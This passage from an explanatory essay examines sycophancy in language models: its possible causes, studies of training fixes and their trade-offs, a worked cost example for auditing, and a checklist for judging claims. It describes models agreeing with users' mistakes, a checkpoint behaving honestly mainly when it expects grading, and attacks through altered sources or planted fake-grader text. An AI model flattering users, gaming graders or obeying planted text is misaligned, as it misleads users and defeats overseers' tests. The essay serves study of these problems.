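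| Excessive in-context updating | False documents, search results and tool results | Teach the model how much weight each source deserves | The model starts ignoring good evidence too |
| Trained habit of agreeing | Conversations that resemble those in training | Better training data | The new data covers only some situations |
| Playing an agreeable character | Emotional conversations, and versions made friendlier by other companies | Train a character who is kind but willing to disagree | A later instruction or round of training changes the character |
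| Seeking the user's approval | Wherever the model can work out what a user would like to hear | Stop rewarding the model for pleasing users | The model finds a less obvious way to please |
| Seeking a grader's approval | Wherever the model thinks nobody is grading, or the grader is easy to fool | Better graders, and audits during training | The model learns to recognise the audit |

### When users are only one source of error

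If a model gives too much weight to whatever it reads, people other than the user can attack it. Suppose a hospital's assistant looks up a drug dose on a web page that someone has altered. The assistant may repeat the false dose to a doctor who had no opinion about it and wanted the correct one. In the source experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a lookup tool's false answer was more persuasive than a user's bare opinion. A developer who assumed the problem was people-pleasing, and trained the model to resist users, could leave it vulnerable to this more effective attack.

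Training a model to resist everyone would be a poor solution. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable. On half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time, while the figures for Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. A test of deference to users alone would make Opus look much better, but Opus followed the reliable source only 6 percentage points more often than the user, compared with 20 points for Sonnet.

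This comparison might only show that some models hold their first answers more firmly, so the researchers also applied fixes to individual models. They used instructions not to be too agreeable and, for two open models, steering. The fixes made models follow both users and reliable sources less, although the instructions mentioned only users. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones).

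Instructions can also worsen a model's performance on other tasks. An instruction to avoid being overly agreeable and to check the user's claims cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, but Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 57.0% to 35.9%. The same instruction barely affected how often Qwen2.5 7B gave in (51.3% before and 48.3% after).

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off when they trained four open models. They measured how often each model dropped a correct answer when challenged without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a note with real evidence. Training Llama 3.1 8B to hold firm on fact-checking questions reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 points. It also reduced justified changes by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference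 note, and by 48.9 when the user presented it as their own view.

The trade-off is common but not inevitable. When Ma and colleagues trained models on both goals together, the models improved on both in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On questions about obscure people and things, Llama's unjustified changes fell by 46.9 points and its justified ones rose by at least 13.5. Developers can only tell whether their own training produced a trade-off by measuring both kinds of change.

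### Better data for a bad habit

A habit should be strongest in conversations like the ones the model learned it from. A habit is less alarming than a hidden aim, but it can still mislead millions of people in the same way. The natural fix is to change the training data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests auditing and reweighting the comparisons used in training, and checking automated judges' scoring rules.

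But an audit of the training data can miss the cause. In Blank and colleagues' study, the training pairs that made OLMo 3 7B sycophantic contained no obvious examples of sycophancy, so someone removing flattering replies would probably have left them in.

Developers can also write new examples. In 2023, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* introduced an easy way to do this. The Google DeepMind researchers took statements known to be true or false, such as the statement that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed, and trained the model to give the right answer either way. They first removed any statement that the model couldn't judge correctly without the user's opinion, because training on those might only have taught it to guess.

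The trained models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no right answer. All but the smallest also stopped agreeing with users about absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, while the smallest began agreeing with every false sum. The researchers didn't test true sums, because the models couldn't reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion. A model that had only learned to disagree would therefore have done just as well on this test.

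Later work shows that this gap mattered. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 questions that models had got wrong, with the user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models trained on this kind of synthetic data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The same models accepted 60.9% to 75.2% when they were told to think step by step instead of being trained on the data. There is no figure for them without any intervention.

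The training also transfers unevenly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut sycophancy in a small model, SmolLM, from 24% to 1% on new questions of the kind used in training. In *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models go along with false premises in mathematics, training Qwen3 4B on about 13,000 problems reduced sycophancy only from 55.6% to 51.0%. We would expect uneven transfer if the training had replaced one habit with another, but narrow training often transfers poorly, so these results tell us little about why the models were sycophantic.

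Two newer methods try to avoid these problems. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) has the model answer a question without the user's opinion, then trains it to give the same answer when the opinion is included. The examples come from the current model because an older model's answers could pass on its weaknesses. But the user in these examples always prefers a wrong option, so the model might learn to ignore users who are right.

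Beigi and colleagues instead rewarded reasoning steps that made the correct answer more certain. Their three models became much better at resisting false claims and still accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of valid corrections. This approach seems more promising, since a model that can check a claim relies less on a general rule about trusting users. However, the models were small, and the method needs questions with known answers, so it can't be used for most disputes or poems.

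### Warmth training

A developer can make a model more sycophantic just by making it friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

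The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. To check whether retraining alone was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models mostly stayed as accurate as the originals, and one improved.

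Nobody had rewarded the warm models for agreeing with mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth often conflicts with honesty in human conversation, so a model that learns to be warm may also learn to avoid contradicting people. This fits the idea of an agreeable character well. Over-updating is a less natural explanation, because the warm models also made more errors when the user had stated no belief. The results don't rule out approval-seeking, since a warmer character might also care more about being liked.

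A company building a companion app could undo the original developer's work on sycophancy without noticing. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Even if one of these works, a customer could weaken it with a single instruction, because telling the original models to be warm also made them less accurate, though less consistently than training did.

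### When the model has an aim

If a model seeks the user's approval, training that punishes agreement with mistakes may only push it towards other ways of pleasing the user. It might overpraise or, more seriously, leave out bad news that the user would never discover. A model that remembers its users would be better at this, because it would know more about what each one likes.

Developers could stop rewarding the model for pleasing people, for example by removing users' thumbs-up ratings from training, but this may come too late if the model already aims to please them. More careful raters would help only if they could recognise a bad answer, which is why Cotra worried about very capable systems whose results look good to the people judging them.

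Developers should test several kinds of sycophancy after each fix. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the instruction that made Llama give in less often also cut its score for positive feedback from 49.4% to 25.3%, but its social sycophancy on open-ended questions rose from 93.7% to 95.3%. This rise doesn't show that the model found another way to please, because it is small, the rate was already close to its maximum, and separate habits would explain the pattern equally well.

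A model that seeks a grader's approval is harder to test, because the test is a kind of grader. Højmark and colleagues compare this to a game-playing program that was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right. It scored perfectly, so no one could tell that it wasn't seeking the coin until someone moved the coin. Similarly, the late o3 checkpoint rarely broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so someone who saw only those runs might have thought the model was fairly honest.

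Training against the bad behaviour might not help. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model punished for breaking promises may only learn that this grader penalises broken promises. It would then behave well wherever it expects the same kind of grading, but perhaps not elsewhere. An attacker might also be able to control such a model by planting a description of a fake grader in a document, since the same checkpoint once followed a stray description of a grader instead of the user.

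They recommend auditing checkpoints during training as well as testing the finished model. Audits could fail in the same way as other tests if developers train the model until it passes them. It would be safer to keep some audits out of training and to include situations where the model has good reason to think nobody is grading it.

### A decision example

A developer often has to choose a fix before knowing which explanation is true. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes. The developer could retrain it on better data and release it, which would be enough if the agreement is only a habit. Or they could do the same retraining but delay the release to check whether the model is seeking approval. The table shows the extra cost of each choice in millions of dollars, using invented numbers.

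| Choice | If it is a habit | If it is an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain and release | 0 | 30 |
| Retrain, delay and audit | 2 | 0 |

The 2 is the cost of treating a habit as an aim, and the 30 is the cost of treating an aim as a habit. If p is the probability that the model has the aim, releasing now has an expected cost of 30 × p and auditing has an expected cost of 2 × (1 − p). The two are equal when:

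p = 2 ÷ (2 + 30) = 0.0625

So the developer should audit if the probability is above about 6%. At 20%, the expected loss would be 6 from releasing now and 1.6 from auditing. If the product were a trivia game in which a missed aim meant a loss of only 3, the threshold would be 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%, and a developer who thought the probability was 20% should release it.

We can also calculate whether a further test is worth paying for. Suppose the developer of the first product could train two copies of the model on opposite accounts of what users like and compare their answers. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the copies would behave alike with probability 0.2 if the model has the aim and 0.9 if it has a habit. If they did, the odds of an aim would fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 18, or about 5%, which is just low enough to justify releasing the model. Running the test first lowers the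 expected cost, averaged over both possible results, from $1.6 million to $1.36 million, so the test is worth buying if its price is under $240,000.

The example leaves out over-updating, which needs a different fix from either of these. It also assumes that an audit would find the aim and that the developer could then remove it. If audits often fail, there is less reason to delay and more reason to limit what the model is allowed to do.

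### Acting early without overstating the evidence

In this example, the developer should take precautions against something they think is probably not there. Some people go further and object to high standards of evidence in AI safety research. They argue that waiting for proof is a mistake if missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm. They point out that calls for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent.

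In their paper on misalignment research, Gupta and colleagues reply that people can act on weak evidence without calling it strong. They think behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Evidence of harmful effects on people strengthens the case for restricting or regulating a model. They ask for causal evidence mainly when someone argues that a system will stay safe in unfamiliar conditions, and they accept that the right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

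This reply seems right. The developer in the example can justify the delay by citing a 20% chance of an expensive problem. Claiming that the model seeks approval wouldn't strengthen that argument, and if the audit then found only a habit, people might take the next warning less seriously. Reassuring claims need causal evidence too. A company can't establish that its model has no wish to please anyone by citing a low score on a sycophancy test.

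A more practical objection is that policymakers understand "the model deceives people" but may ignore a careful description of error rates. Gupta and colleagues would keep such words but have each study define them. Those definitions help people who read the study, but headlines will usually omit them. A summary for the public should therefore use ordinary words to describe the finding and how bad the problem could be, so that the warning doesn't depend on claiming a motive.

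### Judging a report of approval-seeking

A reader who comes across a claim that some model seeks approval can check it in a few steps:

1. Find out what the model did, how often, and what it did when the user expressed no opinion.
2. Check that the researchers changed something besides whether the user gave an opinion.
3. Ask whether over-updating or a trained habit would have predicted the same result.
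4. If a change had no effect, check that the model understood and believed it.
5. Note which models, characters and kinds of sycophancy the researchers tested, and don't extend the claim beyond them.
6. If the report recommends a fix, check whether the model still accepts correct information afterwards, and whether it behaves as well when it doesn't expect to be graded.

The wording should then match what survives these checks. Suppose researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that users like agreement, and gives the user's wrong answer on 40 of 100 questions. The other learns that users like correction, and does so on 12. Here are three ways to report this result, from weakest to strongest:

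- "The copy that had read that users like agreement repeated 40 of 100 mistakes, and the other copy repeated 12."
- "Changing what the model had read about users' tastes changed how often it agreed with their mistakes."
- "The model agreed with users' mistakes because it expected agreement to please them."

The weakest claim needs only an accurate count. The middle claim also needs enough questions and repeated training runs to rule out chance, and two sets of documents that differ only in what they say users like. For the strongest claim, the researchers would have to show that each copy believed its documents, and that training on them hadn't simply taught it to agree or disagree. They could test this by telling each copy about a particular user whose taste is the opposite of the one its documents describe, without asking for any particular kind of answer. If the model is trying to please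 people, both copies should change their behaviour for that user.
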